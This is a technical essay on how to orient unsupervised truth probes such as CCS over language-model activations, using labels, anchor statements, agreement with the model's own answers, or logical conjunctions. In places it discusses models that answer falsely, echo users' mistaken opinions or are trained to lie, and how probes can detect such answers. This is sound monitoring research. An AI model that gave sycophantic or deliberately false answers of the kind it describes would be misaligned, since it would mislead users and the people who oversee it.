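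This is good support for the view that the sign is a minor matter, but the theorem assumes that the components found in the unlabelled data are the classes themselves. Dan and colleagues point out that the argument fails when the boundaries learned without labels differ from the true ones, as they usually will. They proved that a majority vote still finds the right assignment if, within each region, the correct class is more common than any other. The number of labels they require grows with the inverse square of the margin by which it is more common. For a truth probe with accuracy p and equally common answers, that margin is 2p − 1, so their bound depends on accuracy much as the figures in the table do. They also show that with K classes the number of labels grows like K log K, because one has to see an example from nearly every class. Two classes are easier because a single true statement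 identifies both ends of a truth direction.

Labels can orient a direction only if the margin is not zero. Mey and Loog note that when the two classes are almost equally common within a cluster, even deciding which cluster belongs to which class can be as slow as ordinary supervised learning. No number of labels can orient a direction unrelated to truth, but a modest number can expose it. On 20 independent yes-no questions, an unrelated direction will get 15 or more right, or 15 or more wrong, only about 4% of the time. So twenty labels are enough to orient a good probe and to warn of a useless one. Five labels will orient many probes, but they will also give a useless probe a sign without any warning that it is useless.

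A labelled final step is also common outside work on truth probes. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) states that current unsupervised methods need a labelled phase to match what they have learned to the correct classes, then proposes a way to avoid this phase for images of letters.

### Anchor statements

So far the labelled questions have come from the same source as the questions of interest. For example, someone reads 20 film reviews and records whether each is positive. This is impossible when people can't answer the questions of interest reliably. The researcher can instead use anchor statements, chosen because their truth value is certain. These can be simple arithmetic ("7 + 5 = 12"), definitions ("A triangle has three sides") or tautologies, which are true by their form ("Either it is raining or it is not"). Burns and colleagues included arithmetic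 among the questions their method should handle, giving "Is 22+59=237?" as an example.

Mallen and colleagues give a reason to expect anchors to work. They list properties that a representation of truth should have, rather than defining truth. It should be useful to the model, be consistent and unaffected by paraphrase, and correlate positively with human judgement "in confident cases". Reversing a direction preserves the first two properties but flips the sign of its correlation with confident human judgement, and anchors are the clearest examples of confident cases.

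The procedure for anchors is the same as for other labels, with one complication: because of mean normalisation, a list of true statements is not enough. If all the anchors are true and the researcher subtracts their own average μ, then the scores along a direction θ add up to

Σ θ·(φᵢ − μ) = θ·(Σ φᵢ − nμ) = 0

whatever θ is. The average anchor scores zero under both signs, and the orientation set contains no information. The format with "Yes" and "No" texts doesn't prevent this if "Yes" is the correct answer to every anchor question, for the reason given earlier for unbalanced sets.

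Subtracting the average of the original questions instead can give the wrong sign, because sums and film reviews differ in many ways unrelated to truth. Suppose that, along some direction, true statements score 3 above the average for their kind and false ones 3 below it, and that sums in general score 10 lower than reviews. Measured against the average review, "2 + 2 = 4" scores −7 and "2 + 2 = 5" scores −13. A researcher with only true sums would see negative scores and reverse a correct probe. With both, the researcher would see that the true sum scores 6 higher, since the 10-point difference between sums and reviews lowers both scores equally. Each true anchor therefore needs a false one of the same form, and in the question format about half of the correct answers should be "No".

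The false counterparts should differ from the true anchors only in truth, as far as possible. Tautologies make this difficult. The natural counterpart of "Either it is raining or it is not" is "It is raining and it is not", so every true anchor contains "or" and every false one contains "and". A direction's response to those words could then determine its sign. Adding some true statements with "and" and some false ones with "or" removes this correlation. "Is 22+59=237?" has a milder form of the problem, because a direction might respond to the implausibly large answer. Mallen and colleagues built many of the false sums in their datasets by changing one random digit, which a computer can do for any number of examples.

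Vicidomini's pairs are similarly controlled. The false statement replaces one content word ("planet" for "star") instead of inserting "not", partly because negation itself affects the activations and partly because an extra word shifts the position of everything after it. Both statements end in a full stop, where Vicidomini reads the activation. Without the full stop, the last token would be "star" in one text and "planet" in the other, so the difference between the activations would partly reflect the different words. When the full stop was left out, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 at the input layer, instead of exactly 0.5. The model has not computed anything at that layer, so the excess, though small, can only reflect the words. An orientation set built without the full stop would therefore mix differences in vocabulary with differences in truth.

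### What anchors assume

Anchors can orient a direction only if the model has learned whether they are true and the direction separates them at the layer and token where the researcher reads it. The same end of the direction must also mean "true" for both the anchors and the questions of interest.

Vicidomini's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest how much the first condition matters. The AUROC of 0.938 mentioned earlier was for common facts that the model could complete correctly. On CounterFact, which includes obscure facts such as the mother tongue of minor historical figures, the model completed only 32% of a sample correctly, and the AUROC was 0.792. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it was 0.638. Comparing a single true statement with a single false one would therefore give the wrong sign about 6% of the time for the common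 facts, 21% for CounterFact and 36% for the mixture. This means that an axis fitted to well-known facts can be oriented with few labels. However, Vicidomini fitted a separate axis to each collection, so we can't tell from these figures how well common facts would orient an axis fitted to obscure ones, which is what anchors are needed for.

Arithmetic is certain, unlimited in supply and free of opinion, but it may be a poor anchor because models seem to process it differently from facts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained supervised probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 on. For equations with one, two or three operations, truth became readable only in much later layers. It also became readable late for statements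 that required counting how many of five or six listed cities lie in a given country, which suggests that the difference depends not only on subject matter but on whether the model has to work the answer out or can recall it.

Someone who fits a direction to geographical facts at an early layer and orients it with arithmetic statements may be using anchors whose truth the model hasn't yet computed, in which case the sign would be random. This failure is easy to notice because the AUROC on the anchors will be close to 0.5, and the remedy is to read a later layer or use factual anchors. It is harder to notice when a direction separates the anchors well but has the opposite sign on the questions of interest, because the AUROC on the anchors would still be high. This can happen when the anchors are affirmative and the questions contain negations.

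All of this favours anchors that resemble the questions of interest, and the best candidates are often the easiest examples of the same task. Mallen and colleagues ranked the examples in their datasets by difficulty, using for instance the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They trained probes on the easiest quarter and tested them on the hardest. In contexts where the models had learned to answer correctly, probes trained on easy examples did only slightly worse on the hard ones. A probe that ranks hard examples well must have the right sign on them, so the sign carried over too. The experiment doesn't show whether the sign would carry over to a very different task, such as from sums to medical advice.

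Crowdsourcing employers often use the same technique, mixing test questions with known answers into the work to estimate how reliable each worker is. A worker who gets nearly all of the test questions wrong is as informative as one who gets nearly all of them right, once the employer realises that the worker has confused the two buttons and reverses the answers. A worker who gets half of them right is no use. Performance on the test questions is a fair sample of overall performance because the questions resemble the rest of the job. If the job were to judge film reviews and every test question were a sum, a perfect score would show only that the worker can add. Anchors have a similar weakness, since sums are an indirect test of a direction found in film reviews.

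### Does one label make the method supervised?

A critic may object that a method is supervised if it needs any labels to produce an answer, and that calling it unsupervised is misleading. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes CCS probes as trained without labels but evaluated with them. Evaluating an unsupervised method with labels is fine, because measuring accuracy requires them. Labels used to orient a probe, however, also determine its answers.

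Vicidomini's three levels of supervision help to locate the disagreement. Applied to the methods discussed so far, they give the following picture.

| Method | Writing the texts | Estimating the direction | Choosing the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS on yes-no questions | No answers needed, except to balance the set | No labels | One bit |
| Axis from pairs of true and false statements | The writer must know the facts | Only the fact that the two statements differ in truth | One bit |
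| Supervised probe | No answers needed | A label for every example | Follows from the labels |

The critic is right about the last column. Vicidomini concedes the point, calling the axis "label-free" only up to sign and given the paired design, and reserves "unsupervised" for a different result, in which no label or pairing encoded the property the method recovered. The first column raises a more serious problem than the debate about one bit suggests. Whoever writes a true statement and a false one has already labelled both, so orienting the axis requires no extra labels, but the method can't be said to work without known answers. CCS has a better claim to do so, because anyone can attach "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing which is correct. However, Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets.

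The defenders' best reply is in the middle column. A supervised method uses the labels to set all 4,096 weights of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the one-bit method sets none of them that way, so it can't overfit to labels that are few or systematically biased. This is a real difference, even if calling the one-bit method "unsupervised" is a stretch.

Supervised probes did much better than CCS in the 2022 experiments, so it makes sense to train on labels when plenty of good ones from the right questions are available. Using labels only to choose the sign is for cases where they are too few, too easy or too unreliable to define the direction, but good enough to choose between its two ends. This gives only limited protection against bad labels. If the unsupervised search has found a direction for what people *believe* instead of what is true, labels from easy questions won't reveal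 the mistake, because belief and truth agree on those questions.

This objection is strongest when the labels come from the test questions, as in the 2022 experiments. Someone who needs the probe because the true answers are unknown couldn't follow that procedure. On a small test set, choosing the sign this way also inflates the measured accuracy of weak probes, even ones with random weights. Using a separate set of questions to choose the sign avoids both problems. This set can consist of a couple of dozen easy questions of the same kind, half with the answer "Yes" and half with "No", labelled before anyone looks at the probe's scores.

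## Orientation by agreement with the model's own answers

Another way to choose the sign is to compare the probe's answers with the language model's own. The model can usually attempt the same questions, and collecting its answers takes little compute. The researcher runs both on the same questions and reverses the probe if they agree on less than half of them.

This method requires no labels, and the model's answers only have to be right more often than wrong. The orientation set can be the questions of interest themselves, so the sign doesn't have to carry over from easier questions.

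The model's own answers may even be a better guide than human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were right 53.8% of the time on 48 training pairs. A pretrained Llama model given no worked examples was right about 65% of the time. When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeated the model's test in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, it was right about 75% of the time.

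### When agreement gives the right sign

Let *a* be the probe's accuracy with the correct sign, so that *a* is above ½, and let *r* be the accuracy of the model's answers. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is the one given earlier for imperfect labels, with r as the share of correct labels:

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = 1 − a − r + 2ar

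Subtracting ½ and factorising gives

agreement − ½ = 2(a − ½)(r − ½)

The first bracket is positive by definition, so agreement exceeds ½ exactly when r does. With enough questions, the rule therefore picks the correct sign if the model's answers are right more than half the time, and the wrong sign if they are right less than half the time.

The margin is often small, because it is a product of two small numbers. In the 2022 experiments, CCS averaged 71.2% and the calibrated answers 67.2%, which gives an expected agreement of 57%. Keeping the risk of a wrong sign to about 5% would take about 125 questions. That many are easy to collect because they need no labels, but weaker models need far more. GPT-J's two accuracies were 61.7% and 56.0%, which gives an expected agreement of 51.4%. The same risk then requires about 3,400 questions, but Burns and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 from each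 dataset. GPT-J's accuracy also typically varied by about five points between prompts, so r was probably below ½ for some combinations of prompt and dataset.

Orienting a probe that is 80% accurate would take about 1,300 examples with human labels as poor as those for the blog posts, but about 80 with model answers that are 65% accurate.

A model that favours one answer needs extra care. The small model that always answered YES had an r of exactly ½, so its answers could not have oriented anything without a shift of the threshold. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, proved a more general formula that deals with such biases. They write each answer as +1 or −1 and use balanced accuracy π, the average of a classifier's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and its accuracy on the others. If two classifiers make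 independent errors within each of these groups, the covariance of their answers is

(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²)

where b is the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "No". A model that always answers "Yes" has a balanced accuracy of ½ and a covariance of zero with every probe, even on a set where "Yes" is correct 80% of the time. Raw agreement can hide this, so it is safer to calibrate the answers first or to use the covariance.

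### The misleading-prefix experiment

Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer less accurately and checked whether CCS became less accurate too. Before each prompt they put a list of questions with absurd answers, for instance that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so the list might lead a model to answer the next question wrongly even if its activations still represented the right answer.

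Most models' accuracy hardly changed. The average accuracy of the calibrated answers fell from 67.2% to 65.4%, and GPT-J's accuracy rose. The exception was UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions.

| UnifiedQA | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answers | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Expected agreement, if errors are independent | 69.5% | 64.1% |

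Burns and colleagues chose the sign of CCS with the true labels, so they did not test orientation by the model's answers. But the figures imply that the answers would still have chosen the right sign on average, and this doesn't depend on independence. The probe and the model can disagree only on questions that one of them gets wrong. With the prefix, the probe was wrong on 16.2% of the questions and the model on 29.1%, so they could have disagreed on at most 45.3%. In general, the sign is safe whenever the two error rates add up to less than ½, however the errors are related. (These are averages over ten datasets, and individual datasets may have fared worse.)

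The prefix's effect on the model is less clear. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitation of false statements. They also give some evidence for imitation. On film reviews, UnifiedQA's most probable next words were normally "positive" and "negative", but after the prefix they were mostly irrelevant to the review, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix.

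Even if this is imitation, it looks more like distraction than consistent falsehood. Distraction moves r towards ½, where agreement becomes uninformative about the sign. To push r below ½ and reverse the probe, the answers must be wrong more often than guesses would be. The experiment therefore suggests that orientation by agreement can work with fairly unreliable answers, but it doesn't test answers that are mostly false.

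The choice of layer also mattered. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The CCS results in the table come from the encoder. On the decoder's activations, adding the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, close to the accuracy of the model's answers. Burns and colleagues infer that activations further from the output are less correlated with it. Such activations are also better for a probe that will be oriented by agreement. With the decoder, the error rates of the probe and the model's answers add up to 55.6%, so agreement no longer guarantees the correct sign without some assumption about how the errors are related.

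### Mostly wrong answers

If r is below ½, using more questions makes the wrong choice more likely. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate and the model's answers are 35% accurate. They agree on 38% of the questions, so the researcher reverses the probe, leaving it 10% accurate.

This can happen if the questions invite common misconceptions, if the model agrees with mistaken opinions that users state, or if someone has trained or instructed the model to answer falsely. A model's good overall record is only partly reassuring, because people are most likely to want a probe for the questions on which they distrust the model.

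A model's answers can also be near chance accuracy for trivial reasons. Wen and colleagues report that pretrained Llama models without worked examples were right 60% of the time on TruthfulQA, 50% when choosing between two chatbot replies, and 48% when judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Shrivastava and colleagues later noticed that the prompts ended in a space. Llama models normally attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so a prompt ending in a space makes them predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly. When r is this close to ½, such details can determine the sign.

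### Shared errors

The formula needs another term if the errors are not independent. Let c be the covariance between "the probe is right" and "the model is right", each counted as 1 or 0. The probability that both are right is then ar + c, the probability that both are wrong is (1 − a)(1 − r) + c, and

agreement − ½ = 2(a − ½)(r − ½) + 2c

High agreement can now come from the second term alone. In the extreme case, the direction represents the answer the model is about to give. A probe along it agrees with the model on every question, whether the model is right 90% or 10% of the time, so this agreement is no evidence about truth.

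A milder form of dependence is hard to avoid, because some questions are harder than others for both the probe and the model. Suppose both are 90% accurate on the easy half of the questions and at chance on the hard half. Each is then 70% accurate overall, and if their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of the questions. They actually agree on 82% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, or 66% overall. The sign is still correct, but estimating accuracy from this agreement, assuming independence and equal accuracy, would give 78% instead of 70%.

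There is also evidence that different methods applied to the same model make errors on the same examples. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with the top-component method and found that the two always agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. A vote among several probes of one model is therefore a weaker check than the number of probes suggests. Canavan and colleagues asked a model whether comments from a fact-checking website were correct. Almost every prompting or probing method they tried predicted a comment's political leaning better than its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of probes built from many principal components. In such a case, a probe could agree with the model's answers because both track politics.

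### Checking the answers with a probe they oriented

A further objection is that the method is circular, because people want to use the probe to check the model's answers. A probe oriented by agreement always matches the model's answers on most of the orientation set, so it can never show that most of those answers are false. Burns and colleagues make a related criticism of other consistency methods that start from a model's output.

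The model's answers, like human labels used only for the sign, contribute only one bit, the choice of sign, so the probe can still contradict any of them. Suppose the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the other 300 wrong, because those 300 concern a popular misconception that it always repeats. Suppose also that the probe, correctly oriented, is right 85% of the time on both groups of questions.

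| | Probe agrees with the model | Probe disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 700 true answers | 595 | 105 |
| 300 false answers | 45 | 255 |

The probe and the model's answers agree on 640 questions, so the researcher keeps the probe's sign, which is correct even though 30% of the answers are systematically false. The probe then flags 360 answers as suspect. Of these, 255 are false, which is 85% of all the false answers. The check is therefore useful even though the researcher  used the answers being checked to choose the probe's sign.

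The result depends on which questions are in the orientation set, though. If the researcher had used only the 300 questions about the misconception, agreement would have been 15% and the probe would have come out reversed. Near the tipping point, the probe can also reverse without warning. Raising the share of false answers from 45% to 55% lowers agreement only from 53.5% to 46.5%, but it drops the probe's accuracy from 85% to 15%.

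Using agreement to choose between directions, as well as between signs, would be a mistake. A second probe that tracked the model's next answer would agree with the model on all 1,000 questions, so it would look better than the first probe, which agreed on 640. But it would flag none of the model's answers and would be wrong on all 300 questions about the misconception.

### The same assumption in crowdsourcing

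Employers who collect judgements from many workers have a similar problem when no one knows the correct answers. The standard approach goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which aimed to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true response is unavailable. The procedure starts from a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote. It estimates each worker's error rates against that guess, uses them to weight the workers and improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption as conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is given, one worker's response carries no information about another's.

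With at least three workers, their agreement reveals how far each one is from chance. Suppose half of the correct answers are "Yes" and the workers' balanced accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. By the formula of Parisi and colleagues, the covariances are 0.48 for workers 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3. Someone who sees only the covariances can work out that

(2π₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

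so 2π₁ − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and worker 1 has an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.1. The square has removed the sign. A crowd that is usually right and a crowd that is usually wrong produce the same pattern of agreement, just as a probe and its mirror image have the same loss.

Crowdsourcing models resolve the sign ambiguity by making an assumption about the workers' accuracy. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list three common versions: every worker is at least as good as chance, the workers are at least as good as chance on average, or one particular worker is. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most classifiers beat chance. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining labels from many imperfect sources, gives an error bound that requires the sources' average accuracy to be above ½. Orienting a probe by the model's own answers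 relies on the third version of Shah and Zhou's assumption, with the model as the worker that is at least as good as chance.

The assumption is more plausible for a crowd of workers than for a single model. Careless workers answer at random, so their accuracy falls no lower than ½, and people who work separately have few reasons to make the same mistakes. One model's answers to several prompts are more likely to share mistakes, like the answers of one worker who fills in the same form several times.

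Parisi and colleagues also studied a "cartel", a group of classifiers that all track the same false target. If all the classifiers' errors are independent, the covariance between any two classifiers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier. A cartel adds a second pattern to the covariances, so it can be detected without labels. Their method of weighting the classifiers still works if the cartel is small and enough classifiers outside it track the truth. But if all the classifiers are probes and prompts applied to one model, they may all belong to the cartel.

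### How prompting gets its sign from words

Some newer unsupervised methods seem to avoid the sign ambiguity because they work with a model's answers, which are already in words, rather than a direction in its activations.

Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each prompt presents a claim and ends in "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". The score of a set of labels has two parts. Mutual predictability is the sum of

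log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims)

over all claims, where the pretrained model supplies the probabilities. The other part is a penalty for logical contradictions. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Each claim contradicts its partner, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Predictability favours the two sets that treat honesty and correct code alike, either both as the more harmless option or both as the less harmless one. CCS would leave the choice between these two sets unresolved. The model's own answers resolve it, because the model gives a higher probability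 to "True" than to "False" after "honesty is more harmless than lying". That preference comes from what the model has learned about how the words "true" and "false" are used.

Two experiments support this explanation. Wen and colleagues started ICM on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, whereas it should have ended near zero if the initial labels determined the sign. Shrivastava and colleagues put randomly labelled examples in the prompt. When the model chose between chatbot replies, one such example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of the accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On the mathematics problems, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, although correct labels helped more. Random labels can't convey which answer is true, so the examples must have shown the model the form of the task, and the model must already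 have connected "True" with true claims.

Wen and colleagues also ran CCS for comparison. They had to report the better of its two signs, a choice ICM did not require. Even with this advantage, CCS scored lower than ICM, with 67% against 77% on the mathematics problems and 63% against 91% on TruthfulQA. ICM's TruthfulQA result may be inflated. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, its consistency check used information about which answers to a question had the same truth value, so one obvious answer could reveal the others.

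Simpler methods get their sign in the same way. Shrivastava and colleagues had a model label some claims without examples, then used the labels from each round as examples for the next. Canavan and colleagues score a claim by how much more probability the model assigns to "Yes" than to "No", so a high score already means "true". For their unsupervised probes, however, they had to use labels to choose the sign with the higher AUROC. ICM should face the same ambiguity as CCS if "True" and "False" were replaced with two meaningless symbols.

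It is therefore debatable whether these methods are unsupervised. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and related methods as searches for behaviour that is jointly probable under the pretrained model. It describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. The second description also fits this way of choosing the sign, because people wrote the text from which the model learned how to use "true" and in that sense supplied the labels in advance.

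The method can also go wrong because of their usage. A model learns to write "true" after claims that people call true, including popular errors, so r must still exceed ½, though this condition appears in no step of the method. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such techniques may fail where salient and consistent human beliefs are wrong. The search can also fail in other ways. When they reran ICM on the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. A reversed sign would have given about 25%, so the labels had become almost unrelated to the correct answers rather than flipped. The researchers could not have known when to stop the search without their own labels for comparison.

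## Orientation by logic or known proportions, with no answer known

Using labels, anchor statements or the model's own answers means trusting somebody's answers. Logic might avoid this, because true and false play different roles in the rules for "and" and "or". A researcher can use that difference without knowing whether any particular statement is true. This would help with questions that no human can answer and that the model may answer falsely.

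### Two statements in different clusters

Burns and colleagues describe in an appendix how logic can identify which cluster is true. Suppose a probe divides a set of statements into two clusters, with "Cats are mammals" in one and "Rome is in Egypt" in the other. If the clusters are right, one statement is true and the other false. Whichever one is true, the conjunction "Cats are mammals and Rome is in Egypt" must be false, and the disjunction "Cats are mammals or Rome is in Egypt" must be true. The researcher then runs the probe on both compounds and labels the conjunction's cluster false and the disjunction's cluster true.

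In effect, this produces anchor statements whose truth values follow from the clusters instead of from known facts. It only works with parts from different clusters. If both parts have the same truth value, their conjunction and disjunction have that value too, so both compounds should land in the same cluster as their parts, whether that cluster holds the true statements or the false ones.

Burns and colleagues say the conjunction method works in principle, "as long as a model is also able to take conjunctions", but they did not use it for their own results. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* also mentions the method and describes it as completely unsupervised.

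### Why "and" works where "not" does not

Negation can't fix the sign because a statement and its negation still have opposite truth values after true and false are swapped. "And" and "or" differ from negation because the swap turns the truth table of each into that of the other.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
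| F | F | T | F | F |

A mirror-image probe exchanges T and F everywhere:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | T | F | F |
| F | T | T | T | F |
| T | F | F | T | F |
| T | T | F | T | T |

In the mirror image, the column for "not A" is still the opposite of A in every row. But the column for "A and B" now has a T wherever at least one part has a T, which is the rule for "or", and the column for "A or B" has a T only where both parts do, which is the rule for "and". Logicians call this duality. The mirror image's labels would make sense only if "and" and "or" swapped meanings.

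One could also build this into the fit by adding a term to the CCS loss:

(p(A and B) − p(A)·p(B))²

A loss term can penalize the squared difference between the probability a probe assigns to "A and B" and the product of the probabilities it assigns to A and to B. This product is the probability of the conjunction if A and B are independent. For a probe that assigns 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.18 to "A and B", the term is zero. Flipping the probe's sign changes these probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.82, and the term becomes (0.82 − 0.08)², or about 0.55. With this term added, the loss differs between the two signs.

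### How many statements it takes

In practice the probe will misplace some compounds, so the researcher has to look at many of them. The researcher doesn't need to sort the parts into clusters beforehand. Two yes-no questions give four conjunctions, one for each possible pair of answers. Exactly one of the four is true, whatever the correct answers are, so a quarter of the conjunctions in a set built this way are true.

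Suppose a probe is 75% accurate on these conjunctions with the right sign. It calls three quarters of the true ones true, along with a quarter of the false ones:

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

With the wrong sign, the probe calls 62.5% of the conjunctions true, so the researcher chooses the sign under which it calls fewer than half of them true. For disjunctions, three quarters of which are true, the probe calls 62.5% true with the correct sign and 37.5% with the wrong one.

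Nothing in this calculation is specific to "and". If a known share q of the statements is true and the probe's accuracy with the right sign is a, then

share called true − ½ = 2(a − ½)(q − ½)

This has the same form as the formula for agreement with the model's answers, but a known proportion has replaced the model's unknown accuracy. Multiple-choice exams offer a ready supply of known proportions. Attaching each of four options to its question gives four texts, of which one is true. For a probe with 75% accuracy, the numbers are:

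| Share of true statements | Example | Called true, right sign | Called true, wrong sign | Statements for a risk of about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Contrast pairs | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 1/3 | Three options per question | 41.7% | 58.3% | 95 |
| 1/4 | Four options, or conjunctions | 37.5% | 62.5% | 40 |
| 1/10 | Ten options per question | 30% | 70% | 15 |
| 0 | Conjunctions across perfect clusters | 25% | 75% | 9 |

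The result in the last row can't be achieved because real clusters contain mistakes. If the probe is also 75% accurate on the simple statements and its errors are independent, 37.5% of the pairs from different clusters have equal truth values, and about 19% of their conjunctions are true. Choosing parts from different clusters is still slightly better than pairing them at random.

These figures assume that the probe is as accurate on true statements as on false ones. A probe biased towards "false" will label few statements true under one sign and many under the other, even if it can't tell true from false. The choice of sign would then reflect only this bias. Compound statements are prone to this problem because they are longer than simple statements and all contain the same extra word, which may shift their scores.

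### What mean normalisation removes

Mean normalisation is the usual way to remove such a shift, but it also removes some of the evidence. As noted earlier, it removes the difference in truth if "Yes" is the right answer to every question. The expected accuracy of CCS then falls to 50%, according to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A partial imbalance can also reduce accuracy. In a small drawn example with three pairs, where "Yes" is the right answer for only one, subtracting the mean pushes one pair to the wrong side and accuracy drops to 66.7%, even though the direction is correct.

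Imbalance did less harm on real data. On film reviews, the accuracy and AUROC of CCS fell considerably once the split between the two answers reached about 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, they fell this much only at about 10 to 90. The post's main concern is questions with naturally lopsided answers, such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is nearly always "no". Knowing that an answer is rare could help to orient a probe, but the same imbalance makes the direction harder to find. A researcher can avoid this problem by fitting the direction on simple, balanced questions and using the lopsided set only to choose the sign.

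The sign can still get lost at that stage, because conjunctions that are all false are as uninformative after the subtraction as anchors that are all true. A set that is one quarter true does better. Suppose true statements score 3 along the direction and false ones −3, so that the average is −1.5. The true conjunctions then score 4.5 and the false ones −1.5. Under the wrong sign, the scores are −4.5 and 1.5. The average is zero in both cases, but the scores are lopsided, and the minority that lies far out is at the true end. With four options per question, the true option is the odd one out. (The convention of Bro, Acar and Kolda, which gives a tie on balanced pairs, would choose the true end here.)

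One can measure this skew by averaging the cubes of the normalised scores. Squares are the same for a direction and its reverse, but cubes change sign. If d is the distance between true and false statements, the average cube is

q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)d³

It is zero when none, half or all of the statements are true. It is largest when about 21% are true, so sets that are one quarter true are close to ideal.

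The signal is weak in noisy data. If the scores scatter around 3 and −3 in a bell curve wide enough to give 75% accuracy, the probe will classify 48.7% of the normalised conjunctions as true under the right sign, instead of 37.5%. Keeping the risk of a wrong sign to 5% by counting would then take about 4,000 conjunctions instead of 40. Averaging the cubes of the scores would reduce this to about 750. However, scores can be lopsided for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a few unusually long texts, and cubing exaggerates the effect of outliers.

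A comparison within the conjunctions avoids both problems. The researcher sorts them by the clusters of their parts, then checks where the mixed ones lie relative to the other two groups. Without noise, and with cluster 1 as the true one, the scores before normalisation would be:

| Parts of the compound | "And" | "Or" | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in cluster 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One in each cluster | −3 | 3 | 0 |
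| Both in cluster 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The mixed conjunctions, which join one statement from each cluster, fall on cluster 2's side. A conjunction with one false part is false, so cluster 2 is the false cluster. The word "and" and mean normalisation each shift every score in a column by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between the groups unchanged, so neither can affect the result. The disjunctions provide a check, because the mixed ones are true and should fall on cluster 1's side. For a probe that is 75% accurate on both simple statements and compounds, about 500 unlabelled conjunctions would be enough.

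### Tests on compound statements

Orientation by logic has had little testing. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. They also investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time, as nearly all current language models do. Poor performance also makes a probe harder to orient.

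More evidence exists on whether probes can read compounds at all. A series of about 500 CCS evaluations, most of them on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and the rest on Llama 3 of the same size, used TruthfulQA, which lists several correct and incorrect answers to each question. The simple statements proposed a single answer, and the compounds proposed two, joined by "and" or "or". For a conjunction, for instance, the prompt asked whether the correct answer would be both of the two. Activations came from the middle of the network. CCS trained on the simple statements gave these accuracies:

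| Tested on | CCS, Llama 2 | CCS, Llama 3 | Supervised probe, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9% | 75.9% | 98% |
| Two answers with "and" | 74.8% | 75.0% | 97% |
| Two answers with "or" | 63.8% | 61.0% | 97% |

The probes lost hardly any accuracy on conjunctions, so the 75% in the worked example is realistic for models of this kind. Accuracy was lowest on disjunctions, and training CCS on them didn't help, with accuracies of 61.5% and 60.0%. The supervised probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of statement, show that the information was in the activations.

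One possible cause is that "or" is ambiguous, since in everyday English it often means "one or the other, but not both". This doesn't affect Burns and colleagues' argument, because a disjunction of one true and one false statement is true under both readings. It does affect disjunctions of randomly paired statements. If "or" excludes "both", half of these disjunctions are true instead of three quarters, and the proportion of true ones can no longer be used to determine the sign, so conjunctions are safer.

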